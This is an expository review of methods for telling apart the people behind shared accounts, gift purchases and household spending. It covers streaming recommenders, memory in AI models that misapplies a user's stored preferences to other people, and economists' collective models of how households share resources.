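The tests they did report suggest a different explanation. When they replaced the description of the whole account with one based only on the latest program, the share of correct predictions for educational TV fell from 63.4 to 55.1 percent. When they stopped subtracting each member before looking for the next, it fell only to 63.3 percent. The subtraction is meant to keep the model from finding the same person twice. If the model's predictions depended on separating people correctly, removing this step would probably have lowered the share more.

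The model's training is another reason for doubt. Part of it rewards each hidden member's description for predicting the account's next program, regardless of who watched it, so it rewards the daughter's description for predicting her father's next war film.

To show that the model adapts to different accounts, Cheng and colleagues plotted the number of members it inferred for each of ten accounts. The estimates varied, but without the true numbers, the plot does not show that any estimate was right.

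A model can predict the next program well without separating the people who share an account. Suppose a family switches between war films and cartoons once every five programs on average. A model that always predicts the same kind of program as the last one will be right 80 percent of the time. It would be just as accurate for one person who switched between the two at the same rate.

To find out whether a method has separated people correctly, one needs accounts that several people really share and a record of who chose what. None of the datasets in these tests had both:

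| Data | How the accounts came to be shared | Did the test use a record of who chose? |
|---|---|---|
| 272 households | Zhang and colleagues merged the ratings of people who lived together | Yes |
| 300 Netflix pairs | Zhang and colleagues merged the ratings of strangers | Yes |
| 54,000 Netflix accounts | Some customers may have shared them | No |
| Smart TV logs | Families shared a television | No |
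| Amazon records | Researchers constructed them artificially | No |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference between real and artificial sharing explains why LightGC²N did worse on Amazon. Merging two strangers' records leaves out much of what happens on a real shared account. A daughter may watch a war film because the service recommended it to her father, and if they have seen a film together, he may not watch it again alone. Separating merged records doesn't test whether a method can handle these interactions.

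### Who uses a shared account

A streaming service can get better evidence by offering *profiles*, which let people who share an account label their own viewing and keep separate histories. But people share profiles too. Song and colleagues found this in South Korea, where they surveyed 160 streaming users and interviewed 31 people who shared 13 accounts.

Many of the people who share an account do not live together. Of the 160 people surveyed, 58 owned the account they used, 56 were friends or acquaintances of the owner, 31 were relatives, and 13 did not know the owner. Song and colleagues classified the accounts of 143 of them and found that 79 shared mainly to split the cost and 57 shared more casually, usually with family or friends. Some people preferred to share with strangers. One didn't want friends or coworkers to see what she watched, and didn't want to have to make sure they paid.

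Many accounts also had more users than profiles. Eight people shared four profiles on one Netflix account, and at least 16 shared five profiles on another service. Those who split the cost often felt entitled to lend their profile to relatives without telling anyone. One man shared his with his mother, and reasoned that to the others "it would be the same as just me using it." A recommender would also count her activity as his.

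Members also come and go, especially when they share to save money. When a stranger leaves and another takes over the profile, a recommender that does not detect the change will keep making suggestions meant for the person who left. Song and colleagues studied only adults, so their results provide little evidence about how children use such accounts.

Parents sometimes combine their children's records with their own on purpose. In *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), an interview study about Google's records of what people do online, one parent described connecting a tablet, a phone and a laptop to the same account "to see the videos my children watch". Google might be able to tell who was watching from the device used, but only if the children don't swap devices.

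### What separation reveals about a household

Separating the users of an account can reveal things they never told the service. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can help a company work out who lives in a household, which is valuable for targeted advertising, and that people may share accounts partly to avoid revealing this. A service could infer from a handful of film ratings that a family includes a child, even if the family entered no names or ages. Anyone can run the same analysis on any public collection of ratings, even without a connection to the service.

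The objection still holds when the inference is wrong. A company that wrongly infers a second adult may treat a woman who lives alone as part of a couple. It may also mistake strangers who split the cost of an account for a family. According to Song and colleagues, most streaming services' terms allow sharing only within a family. A company could therefore also use these methods to look for customers who break that rule, and would then accuse some who hadn't.

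Other people in the home may be a greater threat to a user's privacy than the company. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) criticizes designers for treating a household as a unit whose members can all see everything. Whoever pays for a shared account can often see what all its users do. Netflix offered separate profiles but no privacy between them, whereas YouTube TV let people protect theirs with a password.

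Suppose a woman watches programs about leaving a violent partner. If the service treats everyone on the account as one user, her partner may see similar programs among the recommendations and wonder who has been watching them. If it separates the users and displays a list for each, he can tell that it was her. Password-protected profiles would help her only if he doesn't know the password and can't see the history some other way.

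A service that recommends programs without identifying who is watching avoids creating a separate record of each person's tastes. But a list that covers every interest in the account is more likely to display one that someone using the account wants to hide. The service could let that person remove programs from the account's record, though its recommendations would then be less suitable.

Asking who is watching would be more accurate than inferring it, and would let viewers decide what to reveal. But Zhang and colleagues note that services avoid login screens because customers find them a nuisance, especially on televisions without a keyboard. And even if the father truthfully says he is holding the remote control, his answer doesn't show whether he put the cartoon on for himself or for his daughter.

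## Marking which purchases and requests were made for someone else

A company may know exactly who made a purchase or request but not whom it was for. A *beneficiary label* records this, for example that a packet of tea was for the buyer's sister, or that a question about a fever was about the user's child. Customers can provide these labels, or software can try to infer them.

### How often people ask for someone else

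Researchers have estimated how often people ask AI assistants health questions for someone else. Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), roughly one in five involved the user's own symptoms or conditions, and one in seven concerned someone the user cared for. If the one in seven is a share of all the health conversations, people asked for others in 14 percent of them. If it is a share of personal health queries, and these are the one in five about symptoms and conditions, the figure is only about 3 percent.

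Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied the complete chat histories donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Software grouped the 202,590 conversations by topic, and a language model sorted the 15,555 about health into twelve question types from the Copilot study. The researchers also classified each health conversation by whose health it concerned: the user's, a dependent's, another person's or unknown.

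Between 46 and 64 percent of health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. The table shows the share that were about a dependent:

| Country | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 11% | 1% |
| Pakistan | 9% | 4% |
| Brazil | 6% | 1% |
| India | 3% | 3% |

An assistant that assumes people always ask about themselves would therefore probably be wrong more often for women than for men in three of these countries.

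The figures are rough. The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and women were a minority of them in India and Pakistan. One researcher checked 100 of the language model's labels and agreed with 82, but those labels were for the type of question, not whose health it concerned. At least a quarter of the conversations in each country were about another person or an unknown one, and some of these may have been about dependents too. For example, a mother may ask what causes rashes in toddlers without mentioning that her son has one.

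Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mainly studied safety, and one of their tests shows why labels matter. They had a language model build a health profile of each user from earlier conversations, then used another model to judge whether ChatGPT's answers were safe for that user. Using the profiles raised the share of answers judged high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. But they compared each health conversation with the user's own profile, which is the wrong one if a mother is asking about her son's medicine. Questions about dependents were too rare to explain much of the increase. However, an assistant with the same check built in might warn the mother about her own stomach ulcer and overlook her son's allergy.

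### Labels that customers supply

Many online shops ask customers to tick a box at checkout if an order is a gift, and some let customers exclude past purchases from the data used for their recommendations.

The gift checkbox is usually for wrapping or leaving the price off the receipt, so a customer who wraps her own presents has little reason to tick it. It doesn't record which relative the present is for. It also doesn't suit errands, since few people would call cold medicine for their father a gift. Excluding a purchase from the recommendation system takes more effort, because the customer has to notice that her recommendations have gone wrong and find the item responsible. It also discards anything the purchase could have revealed about the recipient. Separate profiles help to show which member of a household is acting, but a present that a woman buys under her own profile still counts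 as something she likes.

The coffee and tea example, in which 40 percent of the packets are presents for the tea-loving sister, shows how much incomplete labels can help. Suppose the shop sets aside the packets that the woman marks as presents and infers her taste from the rest:

| Presents she marks | Her taste, as inferred from the unmarked packets |
|---|---|
| None | Tea by 0.055 |
| Half | Coffee by 0.31 |
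| 90% | Coffee by 0.81 |
| All | Coffee by 1 |
| All the tea, none of the coffee | Coffee by 1.10 |

Marking half the presents removes only about a third of the error. In the last row, she ticks the box only for tea, perhaps because its tin looks good with a ribbon. The shop then slightly overestimates how much she likes coffee. It makes a worse mistake about her sister, inferring that the sister wants only tea. Labels that people supply only for certain products can therefore introduce new errors.

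If a shopper never marks her purchases as gifts, the shop can still estimate the chance that a purchase was a present for her sister, but the estimate depends on what the shop assumes about both sisters.

### Recommending gifts

A shop that labels gift purchases well can also use the labels to recommend gifts. In 2017, Kotsogiannis, Zheleva and Machanavajjhala tested this in *Directed Edge Recommender System* with data from LivingSocial, a website that sells deals from other businesses. They picked 100,000 gift purchases at random and collected all the giver's and recipient's earlier purchases, both for themselves and as gifts. They then tried to predict which of eight product categories a person's next gift to a particular recipient would come from.

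They began with purchases that people had made for themselves. They used a user-based recommender, which relies on customers with similar records, to predict what the giver and the recipient would each buy next, and treated each result as a prediction of the gift. With a single guess, the prediction based on the giver's taste was right 19.2 percent of the time, and the one based on the recipient's taste 19.1 percent. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so neither person's taste alone predicted the gift very well.

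Combining the two worked better. Kotsogiannis and colleagues tried adding the two predictions, multiplying them, and learning how altruistic each giver is. In the last method, each giver has a number z between 0 and 1, and the probability that she gives item i is

P(i) = z × (recipient's probability of buying i) + (1 − z) × (giver's probability of buying i)

In the coffee and tea example, the woman buys tea 27 percent of the time for herself, and her sister would buy it 88 percent of the time. If 76 percent of the presents are tea, z is about 0.8.

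This z differs from the concern weight λ, which applies to how much each person values the options. Here the woman behaves as though she tossed a weighted coin before each purchase to decide whose taste to follow. Calling z altruism is also a little misleading, because a giver's mistaken beliefs can distort estimates of z as well as λ. If she wants only to please her sister but wrongly believes that they have the same taste, her estimated z will be 0, as if she were completely selfish.

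The method estimates z in rounds. Each round finds the values of z that best explain the gifts, then revises everyone's taste profile to include some of the gifts they have given and received. The rounds repeat until the results settle. A present counts more toward the giver's profile if she is selfish and more toward the recipient's if she is altruistic. This is a sensible way to use a present as evidence about two people, but a mistake about z will distort both profiles.

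The most accurate method used people's own purchases only to find others like them. It looked at past gifts between all pairs of customers, and gave each gift a weight:

weight = (similarity of the two givers) × (similarity of the two recipients)

A recommender based on past gifts will recommend a spa voucher for a woman to give her sister if people with the woman's tastes have usually bought them for people with her sister's tastes, even if neither sister buys them for herself. Kotsogiannis and colleagues found that methods based on past gifts always outperformed the corresponding methods based on personal purchases, which supports their premise that people choose differently for others than for themselves.

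The size of the advantage is less certain, because the published ranking scores do not fit their definition. The best method scored 56.9 percent when it could suggest three categories and 82.1 percent when it could suggest four, while the method that learns z scored 54.8 and 77.4 percent. Under the stated rule, a correct category in fourth place earns half a point, so the best method's increase of 25 percentage points would mean that the right category was in fourth place for about half of all gifts. The other half could not have produced the three-category score of 56.9 percent.

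More importantly, the test rewards predicting what the giver bought, whether or not the recipient liked it. In Waldfogel's survey, people valued presents from aunts and uncles at about two thirds of what they cost. A system trained on such presents would learn to recommend more of them. To recommend presents that recipients want, a shop would also need to know what recipients thought of past presents, for instance from returns or ratings.

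Using a recipient's purchases also raises privacy concerns. If the sister has been buying books about pregnancy, a suggestion of baby clothes could reveal that she is pregnant. Kotsogiannis and colleagues propose developing algorithms that protect the recipient's data, or letting people declare what they would like to receive. The second would also provide better evidence, since the sister knows her own taste.

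### Treating the family as the customer

A shop can avoid labeling some purchases by making recommendations to a whole family. *Family Shopping Recommendation System Using User Profile and Behavior Data* (Xu, 2017) did this for a shopping mall with 25,550 purchase records. Customers don't normally tell a mall who their spouse or children are, so the researchers identified family ties by telephone.

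The system pools the purchases of all family members and adds up their personal details, such as age and income. It then looks for families with similar purchases and details, and recommends what those families bought. In a test on later purchases, it did better than a similar system that made recommendations to individuals. Some of the improvement may be because a family buys more kinds of things than one person does, which gives any list of suggestions more chances to be right.

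Many of these purchases were probably for someone other than the buyer. The largest category, "infant & kids", accounted for nearly a third of them (8,030). Pooling a family's purchases works well here, because it doesn't matter whether the mother or the father paid for their daughter's shoes. But the system doesn't record that the shoes were for the daughter, so it cannot identify which family member would want a similar pair. It also treats a present for a colleague as evidence of the family's taste.

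### How assistants remember preferences

AI assistants increasingly remember what users have told them. The details vary, but a typical system works like this:

1. The user mentions something in a conversation.
2. A language model picks out what seems worth keeping and saves it as a short note, such as "likes jasmine tea".
3. When the user makes a new request, the system searches for notes that resemble it.
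4. The assistant reads these notes together with the request and writes an answer.

A system can save the wrong preference or apply a correct one to the wrong person. Suppose a woman who prefers coffee mentions that she has bought jasmine tea for her sister. If the system records that the woman likes jasmine tea, it may suggest jasmine tea when she wants something for herself. Or it may correctly record that she prefers coffee, but suggest coffee when she asks for a present for her sister.

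The note needs a beneficiary label to prevent the first mistake, and the request needs one to prevent the second. The first mistake can do more lasting damage because a false note may affect every later answer until someone corrects it.

### Storing a preference correctly

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, criticize existing memory systems for saving what a user said or did without working out what it implies about the user. One of their examples is a gift for a friend, which reveals little about the user's own taste. Each note in their system contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations in which it applies) and its status (whether it still holds). There is no separate field for the beneficiary, but the claim or the evidence can mention that an item was a gift.

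Lu and colleagues trained a language model, the *writer*, to read the user's past conversations and current request and produce notes that seem relevant. The assistant receives only the request and these notes. Lu and colleagues tested the writer with two assistants, based on the Chinese language models Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Ten pairs of short conversations on different topics test whether the system can tell gifts from personal purchases. In one pair, the user begins by saying that they have "really gotten into jasmine tea lately" and later mentions buying some. In the first version, the user bought it again and loved it. In the second, it was a birthday present for a sister who loves it. The user then asks what to buy for themselves at the weekend, and the assistant chooses among getting jasmine tea again, trying something completely new, buying whatever is on sale and asking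 a friend. The expected answer is jasmine tea in the first version and something new in the second.

Both assistants gave the expected answer for all ten personal purchases. For the gifts, the DeepSeek assistant gave it once and the Qwen assistant never did. The notes did not cause these failures, since all ten recorded that the item was a birthday gift for the user's sister.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the test. The user had already expressed an interest in jasmine tea before mentioning the present, and buying some for a sister doesn't cancel that interest. Recommending it again is therefore reasonable, and arguably better than recommending something new, so the low scores do not show that the assistants mistook a gift for evidence of the user's taste. The automatic check of the notes also gave conflicting results. The Qwen model judged that one in ten notes attributed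 the item correctly, while DeepSeek approved nine in ten of the same notes.

A better test would leave out the opening remark, so that the present was the only mention of jasmine tea. If the assistant recommended jasmine tea to the user more often than it would without any mention of the present, it would be making the mistake the test was meant to detect.

#### Preferences that depend on company

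Lu and colleagues' test of scope is more informative. Some of their imaginary users had a preference that applied only in their partner's company, and others had the same preference all the time. An illustration elsewhere in the paper has a user who wants vegetarian food only with a partner. The assistant then had to answer a question about an occasion with the partner or one when the user was alone. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten, and includes a version of the writer that produces plain notes without the extra fields:

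| Preference | Occasion | Full notes, Qwen | Full notes, DeepSeek | Plain notes, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies | With partner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always applies | Alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only with partner | With partner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only with partner | Alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |

The right answer is clear in this test because nothing the user said earlier conflicts with it. The writer recorded the condition in all ten relevant notes, but the DeepSeek assistant used them incorrectly, usually applying the preference when the user was alone. The Qwen assistant made no mistakes with the full notes and three with the plain ones, but with only ten questions this difference could easily be due to chance.

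A third test also showed that better notes help only if the assistant follows them. When users asked the assistant to stop using a preference, the writer marked it as withdrawn every time, but the assistants answered correctly in only one or two cases out of ten.

### Applying a preference to the wrong person

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use stored preferences appropriately. They used a language model to generate over 8,000 pairs of a preference and a request, and people checked a test set of 953. For each pair, the assistant should ignore the preference, consider it alongside general advice, or follow it strictly. The requests cover everyday situations, including wedding presents for friends, farewell gifts for colleagues and holiday presents for pets.

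Some of the best examples of misapplied preferences involve another person. A parent who likes high-protein food asked for fresh, healthy dishes because their child had begun to enjoy vegetables. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu stew, a beef salad and a shrimp stir-fry. A user who enjoys challenging routes asked for a family-friendly drive, and the model proposed a gravel road, stream trekking and a hike along an unrestored part of the Great Wall. In both cases the stored preference was accurate, but it was the parent's rather than the child's.

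Feng and colleagues looked more closely at a request for a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat, from a user who likes a lively home and often organizes small reunions. Including this stored preference made words like "reunion" and "lively", which otherwise had almost no chance of appearing in the answer, much more likely, and the answer drifted toward a party. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency of language models to reuse words already in their input.

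The table shows how often people and models correctly classified preferences that they should have ignored or followed strictly. The instructions asked the models to consider whether each preference applied:

| | Should ignore | Should follow strictly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 24% |

The three larger models were far better at following preferences than at ignoring irrelevant ones. When they wrote full answers instead of choosing a category, they ignored irrelevant preferences only 2 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model.

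These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may do better. Feng and colleagues also do not report gift requests separately, so their results do not show how often models misapply the user's preferences to other people. Many of the preferences the models were supposed to ignore were just off topic. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, a parent who cooks one meal for the whole family may be glad of the extra protein, even if the child only asked for vegetables.

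#### Questions designed to mislead

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, also study assistants that overuse what they know about a user. Of the benchmark's 1,700 questions, 100 are "baiting" questions, which seem related to the user's interests but aren't. One of the four kinds of baiting question tests for "subject confusion". In one, a user who loves art exhibitions asks where to take a young nephew, and an assistant that confuses the two people suggests an art museum. In another, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.

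Hu and colleagues gave six language models these questions with and without a memory system. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less unnecessary personalization. On baiting questions, the models scored 95 to 100 without memory and 19 to 62 with it.

The test exaggerates the problem in two ways. Annotators kept a question only if an assistant with memory had answered it worse than one without, so the scores cover only questions chosen because they cause trouble. The assistants were also told to act as the user's friend and to personalize their answers where relevant. In addition, the test has no separate score for subject confusion, so the drop could be mostly due to the other three kinds of baiting question.

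The benchmark is more useful for understanding how the mistake happens. Memory systems look for notes that resemble the request, and similarity mostly reflects the topic. If the woman asks for a drink that her sister would enjoy, notes about the woman's own favorite drinks will match very well. For baiting questions, the systems found notes that were very similar to the request, with an average similarity of around 80 percent in one system. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness when they used similarity to decide which preferences apply. It correctly rejected only 30 percent of the preferences a model should ignore.

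Hu and colleagues also measured attention in one of the models, meaning how strongly each part of the input influenced the processing of the rest. After correcting for length, they found that the notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question.

### Working out whom a request is for

The wording of a request often contains a usable label. Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, is designed to use such clues. The user may want the assistant to ignore a preference, take it into account or follow it strictly. A language model ranks these three possible intentions in two ways, by how well the request matches what a user with that intention would have said, and by how plausible the intention is for someone with that preference. The method adds the two ranks and picks the intention with the lowest total.

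When the woman asked for "something my sister would like," she probably meant to set her own taste aside. If she had wanted a present that suited her own taste, she would probably have said so.

With this method, the four models correctly ignored irrelevant preferences in 70 to 78 percent of their full answers. GPT-4.1 improved from 2 to 70 percent and still followed preferences whenever it should have. Feng and colleagues also tried the method on failures from a commercial assistant, and it resolved about 80 percent of them. The method works less well with several preferences at once. GPT-4.1 then handled all of them correctly for only 26 percent of requests, up from 1 percent without the method.

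Even when a purchase or request is correctly marked as made for someone else, an assistant still has to decide which of the user's preferences to ignore. LivingSocial givers' own tastes predicted the category of their gifts about as well as the recipients' tastes did, so an assistant that disregarded the giver entirely would fail to predict many of the gifts she is likely to choose. A $20 budget, for example, would limit what the woman can buy for her sister as much as what she can buy for herself, but her dislike of tea shouldn't matter unless she hopes to drink some too.

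## Recovering individual preferences from household spending

Household budget surveys usually record how much a family spent on food, clothes and heating, but not who consumed them. An analyst can't sort the purchases by who chose them either, because a couple may have decided on all of them together. Economists have therefore developed ways to infer from joint spending what each member receives and, in some cases, what each member wants.

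### From one chooser to several

For much of the twentieth century, economists used the *unitary model*, which treats a household as one person with one set of preferences. The model is convenient, but it leaves out how a household divides what it buys. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026) point out in *Individual-Level Inequality* that poverty statistics based on household totals in effect assume that everyone shares equally. A woman in a comfortable household therefore can't be counted as poor, even if she gets very little of the money.

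The unitary model also predicts that a household's spending won't depend on which member receives a given income, because it assumes the household has a single set of preferences. This prediction often fails. Cherchye and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, which found that when the United Kingdom paid child allowance to mothers, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

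Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative in 1988 and developed it further in 1992. In his *collective model*, each member has their own preferences, and together they reach a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, meaning that no other use of the same resources would make one of them better off without making another worse off. The model does not specify how they settle disagreements. A two-person household that reaches such an outcome behaves as if it were maximizing

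u₁ + µu₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two members' utilities and µ is the second member's bargaining weight. If µ never changed, the household would behave like a single person, as in the unitary model. But µ may depend on prices, on each member's wage, or on how well each would do after a separation.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested the two models on Canadian spending surveys. Theory requires a kind of symmetry in a single person's choices. Suppose the price of tea rises by a dollar and she gets enough extra money to make up for it. The effect on how much coffee she buys should equal the effect that a one-dollar rise in the price of coffee, with similar compensation, has on how much tea she buys. A couple can violate this symmetry because a price change may also shift µ. But µ is a single number, so every violation has to come from changes in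 that number, and this limits the pattern the violations can form. (The test needs at least five goods, because with fewer, any violations fit the pattern.)

For couples, the data contradicted symmetry but not the collective model's weaker condition. For people living alone, they did not contradict symmetry. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, criticizes tests like this one for relying on a particular formula for demand, since a wrong formula could produce false violations. But a wrong formula would probably have produced violations for single people too.

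### The sharing rule

Suppose the woman who likes coffee and her sister who likes tea move in together and spend $100 a month on the two drinks. An efficient arrangement gives the woman drinks worth $60. If she preferred some other combination that cost $60, the household could have bought her that instead without taking anything from her sister, so the arrangement would not have been efficient after all. The same is true of the sister's $40. The household therefore behaves as though it made its decision in two stages:

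1. The sisters divide the budget y into shares y₁ and y₂, with y₁ + y₂ = y.
2. Each sister spends her share on whatever gives her the highest utility at market prices.

Household members don't have to literally divide the money. The *sharing rule* describes how the shares in the first stage depend on the budget, prices, wages and anything else that affects bargaining. This simple version applies to private goods, which only one person can consume.

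A change in the sharing rule can look like a change in taste. Suppose each sister has logarithmic utility and spends 80 percent of her share on her favorite drink and the rest on the other. The woman's share of the budget is then 1/(1 + µ). With µ = 1, each sister gets $50, and the household spends $50 on coffee. If the woman gets a raise and µ falls to 1/3, her share grows to $75 and the household spends $65 on coffee. An analyst using the unitary model would conclude that the household had come to like coffee more, although neither sister's taste had changed.

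The household's total alone does not reveal the split. In each of these cases, the sisters spend $50 on coffee and $50 on tea:

| Woman's share | Her spending on coffee | Sister's share | Her spending on coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $40 (80%) | $50 | $10 (20%) |
| $80 | $48 (60%) | $20 | $2 (10%) |
| $20 | $18 (90%) | $80 | $32 (40%) |

### What reveals the split

Economists get around this with *assignable goods*, private goods whose user is known. Men's and women's clothing are the usual examples. They also use *distribution factors*, which *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply* defines as variables that affect members' bargaining position but not their preferences or their joint budget. Its examples are divorce law and the ratio of men to women in the marriage market.

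Suppose a new divorce law strengthens women's position, and an analyst observes the following effects on a typical couple's monthly spending:

| Change | Spending on her clothes | Spending on his clothes |
|---|---|---|
| $100 more in the couple's budget | +$4 | +$3 |
| New divorce law | +$3 | −$1.50 |

The law affects her clothing as much as an extra $75 in the couple's budget would, and his as much as losing $50 would. If she receives a fraction a of each additional dollar, and the law shifts t dollars from him to her, then

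t = 75a and t = 50(1 − a)

so a = 0.4 and t = 30. She gets 40 cents of each additional dollar, and the law moves $30 a month to her. The analyst did not need to know how much either of them likes clothes.

Chiappori originally used time off work instead of clothing. In his model, a man's wage has no direct effect on how his wife divides her time between work and leisure. If she works less after he gets a raise, it must be because her share of the household's money has grown.

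Studies of actual couples have found that bargaining position affects how they divide resources. Cherchye and colleagues report that Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix found that women in the United States received a larger share of household resources where women were scarcer or divorce laws favored them more. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found that spending on each partner in childless Canadian couples depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on their lifetime wealth.

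Relative income is a less convincing distribution factor than divorce law, because it may be related to tastes or needs. A woman who takes a better-paid job may have to buy suits for it. An analyst who assumes that the job changed only her bargaining power will mistake the spending on suits for evidence that she gets a larger share of the household's money.

### From changes in the split to its level

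The analyst in the clothing example knows how the woman's share changes, but not how large it is. Suppose the couple has $2,000 a month and spends $80 on her clothes and $60 on his. Two accounts fit equally well:

| | Her share | Her spending on clothes | His share | His spending on clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | $800 | 10% of her share | $1,200 | 5% of his share |
| Second account | $1,000 | 10% of her share above $200 | $1,000 | 5% of his share, plus $10 |

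The woman's share is always $200 higher in the second account, so both accounts predict the same response to any change in the budget or the law. Economists therefore say that such data reveal the sharing rule only up to a constant. Cherchye and colleagues explain that the constant doesn't matter for judging whether a change in wages or prices makes someone better off. But it could determine whether she falls below the poverty line.

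#### Using single people

In 2013, Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel proposed recovering the level by assuming that people in couples have the same preferences as single people. If single women spend a tenth of their budget on clothes, for instance, the first account is more plausible than the second.

The comparison has to allow for couples sharing some of what they buy. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel give each good a number between 1/2 and 1. A loaf of bread has the number 1 if only one person can eat each slice. A good that two people can fully use at the same time, such as heating, has the number 1/2, because they need to buy only half as much as they would living apart. Their method estimates these numbers together with the sharing rule, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which goods are private.

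Hubner tested the assumption about single people without assuming any formula for demand. The test sorts single people into types according to what their purchases in three periods reveal about their preferences. It then examines whether pairs of people with those preferences, in some combination, could account for how couples spend. The Russian and Spanish surveys cover many periods, so Hubner ran the test on ten combinations of three periods for each:

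| Survey | Couples | Single people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 605 | 463 | Rejected (p = 0.000) |
| Russia | 252–328 | 212–308 | p below 0.05 in 2 of 10 combinations |
| Spain | 93–154 | 4–15 | p below 0.05 in 4 of 10 combinations |

Hubner concludes that the evidence is against the assumption in all three countries, but only the Dutch result is clear. The Spanish samples include very few single people, and prices varied too little in some Russian periods for a powerful test. When Hubner compared Dutch people only with others of similar age and education, the assumption still failed in four of six groups.

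This does not show that living with a partner changes people's tastes, because people who find partners may have had different tastes to begin with. Either way, single people would be an unreliable guide to what people in couples want.

#### Using how clothing responds to the budget

Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur (2013), in *Children's Resources in Collective Households*, found a way to estimate the shares of men, women and children without data on single people. They look at how spending on each person's clothes varies with a family's income and size. Lechene, Pendakur and Wolf later developed a simpler version in *OLS estimation of the intra household distribution of expenditure*. It assumes that the part of person i's own share that goes on clothes is

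aᵢ + b × log(person i's share)

If person i receives a fraction ηᵢ of the household's budget y, the part of the whole budget that goes on this person's clothes is

ηᵢ × (aᵢ + b × log ηᵢ + b × log y)

When log y rises by 1, the fraction of the family's budget spent on person i's clothes rises by ηᵢ × b. Since b is the same for everyone, these increases are proportional to the shares ηᵢ. Suppose that whenever a family's budget grows by a certain percentage, the fraction spent on the man's clothes rises by 0.08 percentage points, and the fractions spent on the woman's and the children's clothes rise by 0.06 each. The man's share is then 40 percent, the woman's is 30 percent, and the children together get 30 percent. Because aᵢ can differ between people, the result holds even if one person likes clothes more than the others do.

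The method's weak point is its assumption that b is the same for everyone. If a man and a woman shared the budget equally but her b were twice as large as his, the method would estimate her share as two thirds. *Gender Inequality in Expenditure* (Blundell, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) estimates women's share of adult spending in Great Britain from 1978 to 2019 using a weaker assumption about how similar people's preferences are.

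The method also assumes that each person's fraction of the budget stays the same as the budget grows. But in an earlier study of elderly Dutch couples, Cherchye and colleagues found that wives in better-off couples received a larger fraction.

Dunbar and colleagues applied their method to Malawi and estimated that a first child receives about 20 percent of a household's resources, and that each further child adds 5 to 10 percentage points. Three children would therefore get 30 to 40 percent in total, or 10 to 13 percent each. If everyone in a household had an equal share, 91 percent of people would have been living on less than $2 a day. With the estimated shares, the poverty rate was about 60 percent for men, 85 percent for women and more than 95 percent for children.

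Arduini (2025), in *Estimating Intra-Household Sharing from Time-Use Data*, uses differences in how individuals spend their time instead of an assignable good. Arduini estimates that among working couples in the United Kingdom, the poverty rate is about 21 percent higher for women than for men.

### Checking the estimates against actual use

Researchers can check these estimates only if they know who consumed what. *Intrahousehold Allocation of Public and Private Goods and Poverty Measurement* (Palacios-Lopez, Gaddis and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey designed for this purpose. In May and June 2024, interviewers visited about 1,000 households in Bangladesh, each with at least one married couple. They weighed food and recorded what each person had eaten the day before. They also asked adults whether they had bought things like phone credit for themselves, another household member or someone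 outside the household, and recorded who used each appliance, room and item of clothing.

Palacios-Lopez and colleagues then estimated everyone's share with the collective model, using eleven kinds of assignable spending, and compared the estimates with the survey's records. Clothing gave the most reliable estimates overall. Many kinds of spending gave good estimates for men, but estimates for women and children depended more on which kind the researchers chose. Food, for instance, worked only for adults. Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti (2021), in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation and Individual Poverty*, had earlier compared the model's predictions with direct evidence on sharing, and their results also supported using clothing.

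Most surveys record only a household's total spending on women's clothing. Palacios-Lopez and colleagues could estimate women's average share from this total, but they needed to know what each woman had received to estimate women's poverty accurately. This may be because the total can hide differences between what a wife and her mother-in-law receive.

The survey's records may also be incomplete, because the person who cooked, usually the wife, reported what everyone had eaten and may not have known about every snack. The records are evidence of what people received, so they can confirm an estimate of someone's share without showing that the model is right about what that person wanted.

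### Tests that need no formula for demand

In a 2011 study, Cherchye and colleagues extended revealed preference theory to households. Their method requires no formula for utility or demand, only that each member's choices be consistent. Suppose the sisters make these purchases:

| Month | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Packets of coffee | Packets of tea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | $2 | $1 | 5 | 2 | $12 |
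| June | $1 | $2 | 2 | 5 | $12 |

June's purchases would have cost only $9 in May, and May's would have cost only $9 in June. If one person made these choices for herself, they would be inconsistent, because each month she turned down the cheaper combination she chose in the other month. But the choices make sense if the woman drinks only coffee, her sister drinks only tea, and the woman's share fell from $10 in May to $2 in June.

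The method searches for a way to divide the household's purchases so that each member's choices are consistent. For goods that everyone uses, it divides the price instead of the quantity. If heating costs $1 a unit, one sister might value the last unit at 70 cents and the other at 30 cents. If no division works, the household's choices contradict the collective model.

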